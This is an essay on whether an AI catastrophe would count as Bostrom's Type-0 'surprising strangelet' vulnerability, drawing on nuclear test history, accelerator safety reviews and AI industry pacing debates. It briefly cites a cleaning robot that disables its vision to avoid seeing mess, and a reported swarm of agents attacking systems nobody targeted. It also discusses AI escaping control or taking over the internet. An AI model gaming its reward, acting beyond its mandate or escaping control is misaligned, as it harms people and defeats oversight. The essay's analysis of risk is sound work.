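# Surprising strangelets and AI accidents: sorting unintended catastrophe by intent, ignorance or destructiveness

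## What are "surprising strangelets" and AI accidents?

"Surprising strangelets" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's nickname, coined in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), for a class of technology that devastates civilization through a danger its users failed to notice. His formal label for the class is the Type-0 vulnerability. An AI accident, as writers on AI policy commonly use the term, is harm from an AI system that behaves in ways its makers or operators did not intend. Neither category requires anyone to intend harm, but it is not obvious whether a very large AI accident should count as a Type-0 event. This raises the more general question of whether to sort AI accidents by what people intended, what they knew, or how destructive the technology itself is.

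The two categories developed separately. "Surprising strangelets" comes from Bostrom, who was writing about technology in general and took his examples from nuclear weapons and particle physics. "AI accidents" comes from machine learning research, where the standard example was a robot that cleans offices.

### The urn and the black ball

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise technology policy. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom uses "technology" broadly, so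 a scientific idea, an institutional design or an ideology could in principle be a black ball. He regards it as an open question whether the urn contains one, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it does not.

The word "destroys" is stronger than the rest of Bostrom's argument requires. For most purposes he uses a lower threshold, "civilizational devastation", which he defines as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts over a decade. At today's population, 15 per cent is more than 1.2 billion people. Bostrom estimates that the two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and that world GDP fell by 15 per cent or less during the Great Depression. He set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when a danger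 would be bad enough to justify drastic remedies, such as pervasive surveillance or a much stronger form of global government.

His typology assumes a world much like the present one. States cannot reliably stop every individual from doing something illegal, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely enough that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Three of his four types are as follows:

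- **Type-1 ("easy nukes"):** a technology makes mass destruction so easy that the few people who want it can almost certainly bring about devastation.
- **Type-2a ("safe first strike"):** powerful actors, such as states, have the means to devastate civilization and face incentives to use them.
- **Type-2b ("worse global warming"):** a great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation.

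In each of these, somebody either wants the destruction or has a standing reason to do what leads to it. Type-0 is the remaining case, in which normally responsible people give a new technology ordinary scrutiny, decide to go ahead, and unintentionally devastate civilization. Bostrom describes it in a note as the limit of Type-1, where the number of ill-intentioned people needed to cause the devastation falls to zero.

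### Teller's worry and Castle Bravo

Bostrom introduces Type-0 with two episodes from the history of nuclear weapons. In the earlier one, the physicists' reassurance proved correct.

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist who later championed the hydrogen bomb, suggested to colleagues at Berkeley that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. In the scenario that Wiescher and Langanke (2024) describe in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, the bomb would heat the surrounding air so fast that nuclei of nitrogen, the main constituent of the atmosphere, would begin to fuse. The energy released would heat more air, and the reaction might sustain itself. The group also considered fusion between nitrogen and the hydrogen in water vapour. Robert Oppenheimer, who was soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, took the idea seriously enough to travel from Berkeley to Michigan, where Arthur Compton,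 the physicist who ran the project's work on plutonium reactors, had a holiday home. They discussed the problem there and concluded that they needed more experiments.

Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the probability was very low. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not deem ignition impossible, as Wiescher and Langanke put it. Bethe later called the idea "such absolute nonsense" in an interview with the journalist John Horgan, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Calculations eventually ruled out ignition, and the first nuclear test, Trinity, did not ignite the atmosphere when it took place in July 1945.

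In the later episode, by contrast, the designers of a bomb underestimated its yield. On 1 March 1954, in a test named Castle Bravo, the United States detonated an early thermonuclear bomb with lithium fuel at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The designers had calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the bomb yielded 15 megatons, about a thousand times the Hiroshima explosion.

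Bostrom gives the usual explanation. Lithium has two stable isotopes, lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers assumed that only lithium-6 would take part in the reaction, but lithium-7 contributed more energy. This is plausible on its face. A neutron that strikes lithium-6 produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Lithium-7 also produces tritium, but only if the neutron is fast, and physicists had barely studied that reaction before the test. One of the first published papers on it came out on the day of the explosion. Its estimate was about seven times too low, although it covered only one of the ways the reaction can go.

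The story is also wrong, according to two scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, ran the laboratory's modern computer codes on Bravo and found that reactions in lithium-7 added little to the yield. They asked colleagues at Livermore, the other American weapons design laboratory, to check this independently, and those colleagues got similar results with their own codes. Bates and Chadwick agree that the 1950s treatment of lithium-7 was crude, but say this does not explain an error of this size. They speculate that the designers may have had poor equations of state, the formulas for how a material's pressure depends on its density and temperature, but they think the real reason may never be fully understood.

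Bostrom's argument needs only the fact that competent specialists made a careful calculation and missed by more than a factor of two, well outside their own stated range, which is still true. But if Bates and Chadwick are right, seventy years of hindsight and far better computers have still not identified the mistake, so it can't be explained by the experts overlooking one checkable fact about one isotope. That is less comforting for anyone who hopes that another round of review will catch the next mistake.

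Bostrom then combines the two episodes by imagining that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and that this was as easy to overlook as the error in the Bravo calculation. All life on Earth would have ended in 1945. He calls this imaginary history "Castle Bravissimo", and it leads him to define a Type-0 vulnerability as a technology with a "hidden risk" that makes the "inadvertent" devastation of civilization the "default outcome" of discovering it. Castle Bravissimo fits this definition only imperfectly, because he uses "inadvertent" more narrowly than "unintended", so he looks for a cleaner example.

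A strangelet is a hypothetical particle made of roughly equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks. The protons and neutrons in ordinary matter are made of only up and down quarks. Some physicists have proposed that matter containing all three, called strange matter, might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. If it were, a strangelet with the right properties could turn the nuclei it touched into more strange matter, which would then convert further nuclei. Nobody has confirmed that strangelets exist. In Bostrom's scenario, an experiment at a particle accelerator sets off this process and it consumes the planet.

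He does not think this likely. Physicists have analysed the possibility, and the related fears that an accelerator might create a stable black hole or upset the vacuum of space, and have found the chance negligible. He worries that such an analysis might contain a hidden flaw, as the Bravo calculation did. The experimenters in the scenario have done nothing that a reasonable colleague would have advised against.

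### Accidents in AI

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from a machine learning system, meaning one that learns what to do from data or from trial and error. This behavior may emerge because the designers specify the wrong objective function (the mathematical statement of what the system should maximize), take too little care over the learning process, or make some other mistake in building the system. Amodei, Olah and colleagues wrote the paper to turn a rather speculative debate about dangerous machines into a list of problems that researchers could start on at once.

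Amodei and colleagues use a cleaning robot for most of their examples. It might knock over a vase because the direct route is quicker and its objective doesn't mention vases. If it is rewarded for an office free of messes, it might disable its vision so that it finds none. While experimenting with ways to mop, it might put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Habits it picked up in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. In all these cases, the designer wanted a clean room and did not intend any damage. Amodei and colleagues chose small examples because they thought people could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligent machines, and that extreme scenarios encouraged imprecise talk.

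Their paper also describes accidents more loosely. "Very broadly", they write, an accident is a situation in which a designer had some task in mind and the system "produced harmful and unexpected results". The change in wording is important, because a result is *unintended* if the designer didn't want it and *unexpected* if the designer didn't foresee it. If a designer knows that the robot tends to break vases but switches it on anyway because the office is filthy, the broken vases are unintended but expected. The distinction makes no difference to a list of research problems, and the paper does not choose between the two descriptions.

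Policy writers took up the first wording. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, report that the prevailing approach by then was to divide AI risks into accidents and misuse. Misuse is unethical use of AI, most clearly when it is malicious, as with fabricated videos for political disruption or drones converted into bombs. Accident risks are "harms arising from AI systems behaving in unintended ways", and the typical example is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think this division leaves out a great deal. They add a structural perspective, which looks at how AI and the incentives around it shape each other, because harm can occur even when nobody misuses a system and every system works as designed.

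Both of these definitions lack the size threshold that Type-0 has, so a broken vase is as much an accident as a crashed power grid would be. "AI accident" also describes an episode in which a system did harm that nobody wanted, whereas "Type-0" describes a technology whose discovery leads to disaster in the ordinary course of events. One catastrophe could fit both descriptions, but showing that it was an accident does not show that it was Type-0.

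### Intent, ignorance and destructiveness

These definitions use three separate criteria. The *intent criterion* sorts harms by whether anyone meant them, which separates accidents from misuse. The *ignorance criterion* sorts them by whether the people who caused them knew of the hazard. It appears in Bostrom's "hidden risk" and in the "unexpected results" of Amodei and colleagues. The *destructiveness criterion* asks whether the technology tends to cause disaster even when people use it with ordinary care. Bostrom includes it with the words "default outcome", but neither definition of an AI accident has anything like it.

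Castle Bravo shows how these tests can give different answers. American officials meant to explode a very large bomb, but they did not mean it to be two and a half times as large as planned or to irradiate anyone. By the intent criterion, the unplanned yield and the harm from the fallout were therefore accidental. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* (2020). The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) records the evacuation of 236 Marshall Islanders and 28 American servicemen, and the contamination of 23 Japanese fishermen whose boat had been 14 miles outside the official danger area. One of the fishermen died that September of a liver ailment that the radiation may have aggravated. Some of the islands remained uninhabitable for years.

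It was also unforeseen, with one qualification. The yield fell far outside the range that the designers had thought possible, but they knew that a bomb of this kind would produce fallout. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), an official American history, reproduces a forecast of where the winds would carry particles, which the task force issued nine hours before the shot. The planners did not know how large the hazard would be or how far it would reach. That is enough to meet the criterion on any ordinary reading, though a strict reader could object that they knew of the danger and underestimated it.

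Bravo clearly falls short on destructiveness. Kunkle and Ristvet put the number of islanders overexposed to radiation at about 665, which was a calamity for small atoll communities but is far below 15 per cent of humanity. Such harm was also unusual. The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, and Bravo is the only American test anywhere that Kunkle and Ristvet count as having done prompt harm to civilians. Hydrogen bombs could still devastate civilization in a war, but somebody would have to decide to launch them, and Bostrom would classify that as Type-2a.

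## Would an AI catastrophe count as a Type-0 event?

Even if an AI system devastated civilization by Bostrom's measure, which Castle Bravo did not, the event would probably not be Type-0, based on evidence from 2025 and 2026. The people building advanced AI know about the danger, and several have said they would slow down if their rivals did too. The case is therefore closer to Type-2a, in which powerful actors have incentives to do something that could devastate civilization. One narrower kind of AI catastrophe would be Type-0, though, and cooperation between the companies would not prevent it.

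Some AI catastrophes are clearly not Type-0. If terrorists used an AI model to design a pathogen, the vulnerability would be Type-1, because Type-0 involves no ill-intentioned people. If a state used AI to disarm a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, the vulnerability would be Type-2a. The remaining candidates are cases where developers build a system in good faith and then lose control of it.

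### Can a famous risk be hidden?

A Type-0 event requires a "hidden risk", but people have discussed the risk from advanced AI openly. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern machine learning.

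Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and first author of the 2016 paper about cleaning robots, has also given warnings. In January 2026 he warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilization-level damage unless people intervened quickly and intelligently, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. In September, after a swarm of OpenAI's software agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a more capable swarm with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

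The publicity about AI risk does not settle whether an AI catastrophe would count as a Type-0 event, because Bostrom's model case is also public. Physicists published an analysis of accelerator disasters in 2000, and Bostrom co-wrote another in 2005. In his strangelet scenario, the risk is hidden because the reassuring analysis contains a mistake that nobody has found. A risk can therefore be well known and still hidden if decision-makers have examined it competently and wrongly concluded that it is negligible.

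AI developers are not quite in that position. The physicists who assessed accelerators reported a negligible chance of disaster, whereas Amodei has said the danger from his own industry is real. He knows the risk exists, but he might not know how large it is or how a catastrophe would come about.

Governments are harder to classify. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported Amodei's September appeal and quoted President Trump, who blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns. If a government that took this view made the decisive choice, one could say the risk was hidden from it. But a leader who dismisses a warning from the engineers makes a different mistake from a physicist whose careful calculation is wrong, and Bostrom's definition fits the physicist's mistake much better.

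### Default outcomes and ordinary scrutiny

A Type-0 technology must also lead to devastation by default. AI in general doesn't, since many people already use it without that result. The technology would have to be something more specific, such as a system capable enough to escape human control and do damage on a global scale.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can inspect it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the way some people imagine building AI, as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", and thinks developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. If he is right, disaster would result from bad choices about AI and would not be the default outcome of discovering it.

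Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees about how much care would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He does not think developers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI. On that view, the care a conscientious company now takes could still end in catastrophe. If we assume for the rest of this argument that Lifland is right and devastation is the default, there are still two conditions to meet.

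In note 26, Bostrom describes the people involved in a Type-0 event as "normally responsible actors" who go ahead after an ordinary amount of scrutiny. AI companies do scrutinise their models. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, Anthropic commits to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to having outsiders review it in some circumstances, which is a lot of scrutiny by the standards of the software industry.

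But the scrutiny often fails to produce an answer. Anthropic (2026) gave the example of biological weapons when it announced the policy. Its models pass most of the tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests are not enough to show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. The company added safeguards as a precaution. AI developers therefore sometimes go ahead without a confident answer, unlike the accelerator physicists, who had one, although it is wrong in Bostrom's scenario.

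Some colleagues of AI developers doubt that they are acting responsibly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel. One resignation does not prove recklessness, but it makes the case less like the strangelet scenario, where no reasonable colleague would have objected.

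### Castle Bravissimo and the race for the bomb

The hardest condition to meet is that the devastation be "inadvertent". Bostrom explains the term by discussing a problem with Castle Bravissimo, his imaginary history in which the first nuclear test ignites the atmosphere.

In the simple version, the physicists overlook the danger. Bostrom then changes the story so that they are partly aware of it. Careful calculations show a 1 per cent probability of ignition, and the physicists know that another ten years of study would reveal whether the true chance is zero or one. The 1 per cent reflects their uncertainty, since the atmosphere either can burn in this way or can't. Presumably they would think it highly desirable for humanity to wait ten years before developing nuclear weapons. Bostrom adds in a note, "And if 10 years, why not permanently".

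The Americans would also have feared that Germany had an advanced bomb project, and that Hitler would not stop for a 1 per cent risk of destroying the world. Bostrom notes, however, that an account by Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, suggests that the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed a runaway reaction with Hitler, and that this may have further dampened Hitler's enthusiasm for the bomb. The Americans could not have counted on that, and might have concluded that a test was worth the risk because it made a Nazi nuclear monopoly less likely.

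If the atmosphere then caught fire, it would be an accident in the sense that nobody wanted it. But the physicists went ahead because they were in a race. If the United States and Germany had been able to make a binding agreement, both could have waited for the ten-year study. Bostrom therefore says this version also fits Type-2a, except that the devastation is a risk rather than a certainty. Economists would call it a risk externality, because most people exposed to the danger have no say in the decision.

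Bostrom keeps such cases out of Type-0 by stipulating that "inadvertent" harm must come from bad luck, not from a failure to coordinate. In a Type-0 case, the key actors would go ahead even if adequately coordinated, because they believe the benefits outweigh the costs. They are wrong, and the costs turn out to be large enough to devastate civilization.

The wording of his definitions reflects the same idea. For the other three types, he specifies that the vulnerability exists in the "semi-anarchic default condition", his term for the loosely governed world that his typology assumes. He omits this phrase from the definition of Type-0. A world government could make a Type-0 mistake just as rival states could. In another note he says that leaders with stronger surveillance powers might be more or less prone to such foolish decisions.

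This is why Bostrom replaces Castle Bravissimo with strangelets. Physicists at an accelerator are not trying to beat an enemy to a weapon, and they would lose little except knowledge if they waited a decade. But he concedes in note 31 that coordination problems may play some part in the new example too. The officials who fund science may care more than taxpayers do about satisfying curiosity, and less about keeping risks low. Countries also compete for prestige, so the world might build more accelerators than a well-coordinated public would choose. Bostrom thinks coordination problems affect this case less than the nuclear one, so even his best example passes the test only to a degree.

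In note 29, Bostrom discusses AI as a possible real-world counterpart to the nuclear race. He writes that competition to build superintelligence could make the leading developer choose between launching its system before it was safe and giving up its lead to a rival "willing to take greater risks". The rival corresponds to Hitler in Castle Bravissimo, and Bostrom classifies the case as Type-2a. In 2019 he was describing what could happen "in unfavorable circumstances", so whether the classification fits the industry now depends on what the developers would do without a race.

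### What developers say they would do

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that a slightly slower pace of AI development might be good "so that we can get this right societally". Amodei agreed that it "would be better for the world". Both said they could not slow down alone. Shakeel Hashim called this a prisoner's dilemma in his Transformer report on their remarks, *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*.

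In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing even if the other stops. Hassabis described a slightly more hopeful situation when Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to join, and he answered "I think so". If every company felt that way, each would mainly need assurance that the others had stopped. In either situation, racing would be a coordination failure, since the companies would all prefer an agreement they could rely on.

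Hassabis's answer is weaker evidence than it appears. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the full question from the journalist Robert Wright. It was about a pause to give regulation time to catch up and society time to adjust. A person could want that while still believing superintelligence is worth building. An executive also risks nothing by supporting a pause he thinks will never happen.

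A company's formal commitments are better evidence, and Anthropic dropped an important one in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

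Anthropic attributed the change to a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. This is close to the choice in Bostrom's note 29, but Anthropic also wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for a situation it expected. In the accompanying announcement, it also blamed an anti-regulatory political climate and the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. That difficulty is a problem of ignorance, which an agreement between companies would not remove.

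An appendix to the February policy sets out what Anthropic would do under different assumptions about its rivals. The commitments apply to "highly capable" models, which the company provisionally defines as those that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one.

- **Anthropic is clearly in the lead.** It will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that its lead is significant.
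- **All relevant competitors have strong safety measures.** It will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay for as long as that takes.
- **A competitor has one better safeguard that Anthropic could copy cheaply.** It will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay.

The commitment to delay when in the lead may seldom apply. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, judged that it was unclear which developer was ahead and that any lead amounted to a few months. Anthropic also issued three more versions of the policy between April and May, so the appendix is best read as a record of its thinking in February. At that time, the company would have waited longer if it trusted its rivals to be careful, but only until somebody made a good enough argument for safety.

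By the summer, many of the industry's staff had endorsed the same diagnosis. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" progress (text reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the American government to help develop the means to slow down later, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

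Amodei did ask for one in September. He proposed a plan in which Anthropic would take the first step alone, by giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The second step, limiting the rate of progress, would need agreement among companies in democratic countries, and the third would need agreement with authoritarian governments. *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed and that Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace. But by 16 September, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026) was reporting a split in the wider industry over whether to coordinate a slowdown.

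In April, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, noted in *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026) that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei were among the people supposedly trapped in the race. All four said that AI posed a huge risk, so she asked what was stopping them from settling the matter among themselves. If nothing is, they are racing by choice, and it is harder to blame a coordination failure. The September declarations partly support her point, since agreement in principle took less than a day. But Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, and an agreement among the four men would not bind developers in China.

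These statements are good evidence that competition is making AI development faster than its leaders would like, but much weaker evidence that developers would stop if they coordinated. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted developers to have enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had.

### Would coordinated actors build it anyway?

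Bostrom's test is whether coordinated actors would "proceed". For AI, that involves deciding both whether to build superintelligence and how soon. A catastrophe is a coordination failure if coordination would have led developers to abandon the project, or to build the system later and use the extra time to find the fault. If they would have taken the extra time, missed the fault and launched anyway, the race hastened the disaster but did not cause it.

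Bostrom's 2026 paper bears on the first decision. He asks when a planner should launch superintelligence if the planner cares only about people who are alive now. He assumes that these people have an average of 40 years left to live. Successful superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's risk of death at about that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that launching the system kills everyone immediately, a launch raises average life expectancy when

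(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If success would add only 20 years of life, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 33 per cent.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. In a second model the planner can wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let *p*₀ be the risk today and *r* the rate at which research reduces it, and let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). The best time to wait, in years, is

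*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Suppose that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the planner should wait a little over nine years. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, the wait is about eight months. In both cases the planner then launches with a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone, because beyond that point the people who would die of ordinary causes during a further delay outweigh the gain in safety. With a starting risk of 5 per cent, there is no wait at all.

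At a 1 per cent risk, the figure in Castle Bravissimo, an immediate launch is best under the formula unless research can remove more than about 90 per cent of the risk every year. Yet Bostrom supposed that the Manhattan Project's leaders would have wanted humanity to wait ten years because of the same risk. Much of the difference arises because AI might cure ageing, while an atomic bomb would not. A coordinated world that expected very large benefits from AI might knowingly accept a danger that it would never accept for a weapon.

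Bostrom's more elaborate models change the timing but not the result. In many of them, it is better to pause briefly, for months or a few years, after developers have a system capable enough to launch but before they deploy it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest then, because researchers can study the actual system.

The paper does not establish what coordinated actors would do, though. Bostrom leaves out the interests of future generations, and he notes that when he counted them in earlier work, he found that even very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely. He also says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, reads the paper as an argument for rushing ahead and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. So the outcome of the coordination test depends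 on whose interests the actors serve. A body that represented only people now alive, and accepted Bostrom's numbers, might go ahead at a risk that trustees for future generations would refuse.

The paper is also difficult to use in support of a Type-0 reading for another reason. Suppose the planner launches at a 19 per cent risk and everyone dies. Nobody intended this and no race caused it, but the risk was not hidden, and the planner had taken this outcome into account. One could call the result bad luck, which is part of Bostrom's account of inadvertence, but the actors would not have been wrong about the potential harm. A catastrophe that coordinated people had openly risked does not fit neatly into any of his four types.

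### The best case for Type-0

A real Type-0 case requires people who mistakenly believe that the risk is small. Amodei may be such a person. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, the January 2026 essay in which he warned of civilization-level damage, he also wrote that he believed "deeply in our ability to prevail". In November he was more specific, giving three reasons for thinking that a halt to AI development was infeasible or undesirable: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believed it was possible to build AI safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he wrote, "we would stop".

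The worry about authoritarian states is the same kind of reason as the fear of a German bomb, and a reliable agreement with those states would remove it. His other two reasons would remain under any agreement. Bostrom attributes these same beliefs to the actors in a Type-0 case, who go ahead because they expect to do more good than harm.

Suppose the coordination Amodei asks for succeeds. The companies slow down together, China joins them, and they use the time for safety research. In his September essay, Amodei thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. After the slowdown, the developers present a strong argument that their system is safe, the evaluators accept it, and the developers launch the system. If Lifland is right that the work needs many more years, the argument contains an error that nobody in charge has noticed. The resulting disaster is Type-0, or very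 close to it, because coordination has removed the race as a cause and left only a shared mistake.

One objection is that the developers in this story would have heard Lifland's warning and decided that he was wrong. This makes an AI catastrophe a less clear example of a Type-0 event than strangelets, but it could still count, since the developers may not have known how large the risk was. Much depends on how well they had examined the question. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei tends to assert that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job, without really arguing for it. If Mowshowitz is right, this optimism has not yet had the sort of scrutiny that the Bravo designers gave to their bomb's yield.

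A catastrophe caused by a mechanism that nobody has described would be a purer example of a Type-0 event. Developers test for dangers they have already listed, which in Anthropic's February policy are chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research in sensitive fields. A system that could cause a catastrophe by some other route might pass every test. Bostrom thought hidden risks were most likely to be significant when a technology creates "historically unprecedented conditions", and AI systems that design their own successors would do that. But nobody can estimate the probability of a mechanism that nobody has thought of, so this remains only a possibility.

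After an AI catastrophe, it would be more useful to ask whether any warning had been specific enough to change what a careful developer would have done than whether somebody had seen it coming. The warning "We might lose control of AI" covers almost any mechanism, including ones that the people who gave it never imagined, so it would be easy to say afterwards that the catastrophe had been foreseen. The designers of Castle Bravo could not have worked out what to recalculate from a general fear that a bomb might be bigger than expected.

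## How are hidden hazards ruled out in physics, and can the same be done for AI?

Physicists have ruled out hidden hazards in two main ways. They have shown that a feared process would run out of energy or lack something it needs, and they have pointed to places in the universe where it would already have happened if it could. AI developers can sometimes make a version of the first argument by showing that a system lacks the ability to cause a disaster, but they have no good equivalent of the second. Even in physics, critics kept finding gaps in the safety arguments after the experiments had started.

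### Why the atmosphere does not burn

In 1946, the year after the Trinity test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote a classified Los Alamos report, LA-602, on whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Fusion can spread through air only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it, so they tried to show that the losses are always greater.

To estimate production, they considered the reaction they feared most, in which two nitrogen nuclei fuse and break up into a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). Where they lacked data, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that every fusion released the maximum energy available, 17.7 million electronvolts, and that nuclei fused whenever they touched with enough energy to overcome their electrical repulsion.

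Air hot enough for fusion loses energy mainly through X-rays, which electrons that have broken loose from their atoms give off as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. Wiescher and Langanke explain that the three men called the ratio of energy lost to energy produced the "safety factor". It shrinks as the temperature rises, but its minimum was still about 1.6, at temperatures far above the few million degrees to which a bomb heats the air.

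There were other obstacles besides the seemingly thin margin of 1.6. Alpha particles from the reaction travel about 57 metres through air before they stop, so a smaller fireball would leak much of the energy it needed. Heating a large enough sphere would take a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic metres. Even with such a bomb, light crossing such a large fireball would collide with the hot electrons and carry off more of their energy.

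Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) points out that they still left a "distant probability" that burning might spread in some more complicated way than they had analysed. They also recommended further work, because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* makes the stronger claim that physicists already knew before Trinity that ignition was impossible.

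In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nuclei such as nitrogen fuse, without directly telling the experimenters why. According to Wiescher and Langanke, nitrogen fused less readily than the 1946 report had assumed, so the real safety margin was larger.

They also mention a reaction that the report did not consider, in which neutrons from nuclear explosions turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14. By the 1960s, weapons tests had doubled the relative concentration of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. Leaving this out was not a mistake, since the reaction has nothing to do with ignition. But a proof that bombs cannot ignite the air does not rule out other effects on it.

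### Four conditions for a dangerous strangelet

Teller and his colleagues knew what air consists of, but half a century later physicists had to assess a danger from strangelets, which may not exist.

The machine was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a comment by the physicist Frank Wilczek, who thought it a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the collider might produce strangelets. He added that a disaster was "not plausible", but newspapers took up the story. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a safety report.

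Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, broke the strangelet scenario into four conditions, all of which would have to hold:

- Strange matter is stable in bulk, without the enormous pressure found inside a neutron star.
- Very small lumps of it survive for at least a short time, since a collision could produce only very small ones.
- Collisions between heavy nuclei can actually make such a lump.
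- The lump has a negative electric charge, so that it attracts atomic nuclei. A positive one would gather a cloud of electrons and sit harmlessly in whatever material it landed in.

They thought each of these unlikely. Searches had found no stable strange matter anywhere in the universe. Theory suggested that surface effects would make small lumps unstable, and that the most stable kind would almost certainly have a positive charge. RHIC was also a poor place to make strangelets, because its violent collisions should produce fewer of them than collisions in older, less powerful machines. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) describes dedicated searches at two of those older machines, one at Brookhaven and one at the European laboratory CERN, which found no strangelets.

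Jaffe and colleagues conceded that physicists could use the theory of quarks only imperfectly to predict complicated phenomena. But they trusted it when it gave a safety margin of many orders of magnitude and when several separate arguments would all have to fail for a catastrophe to happen.

### Has nature already run the experiment?

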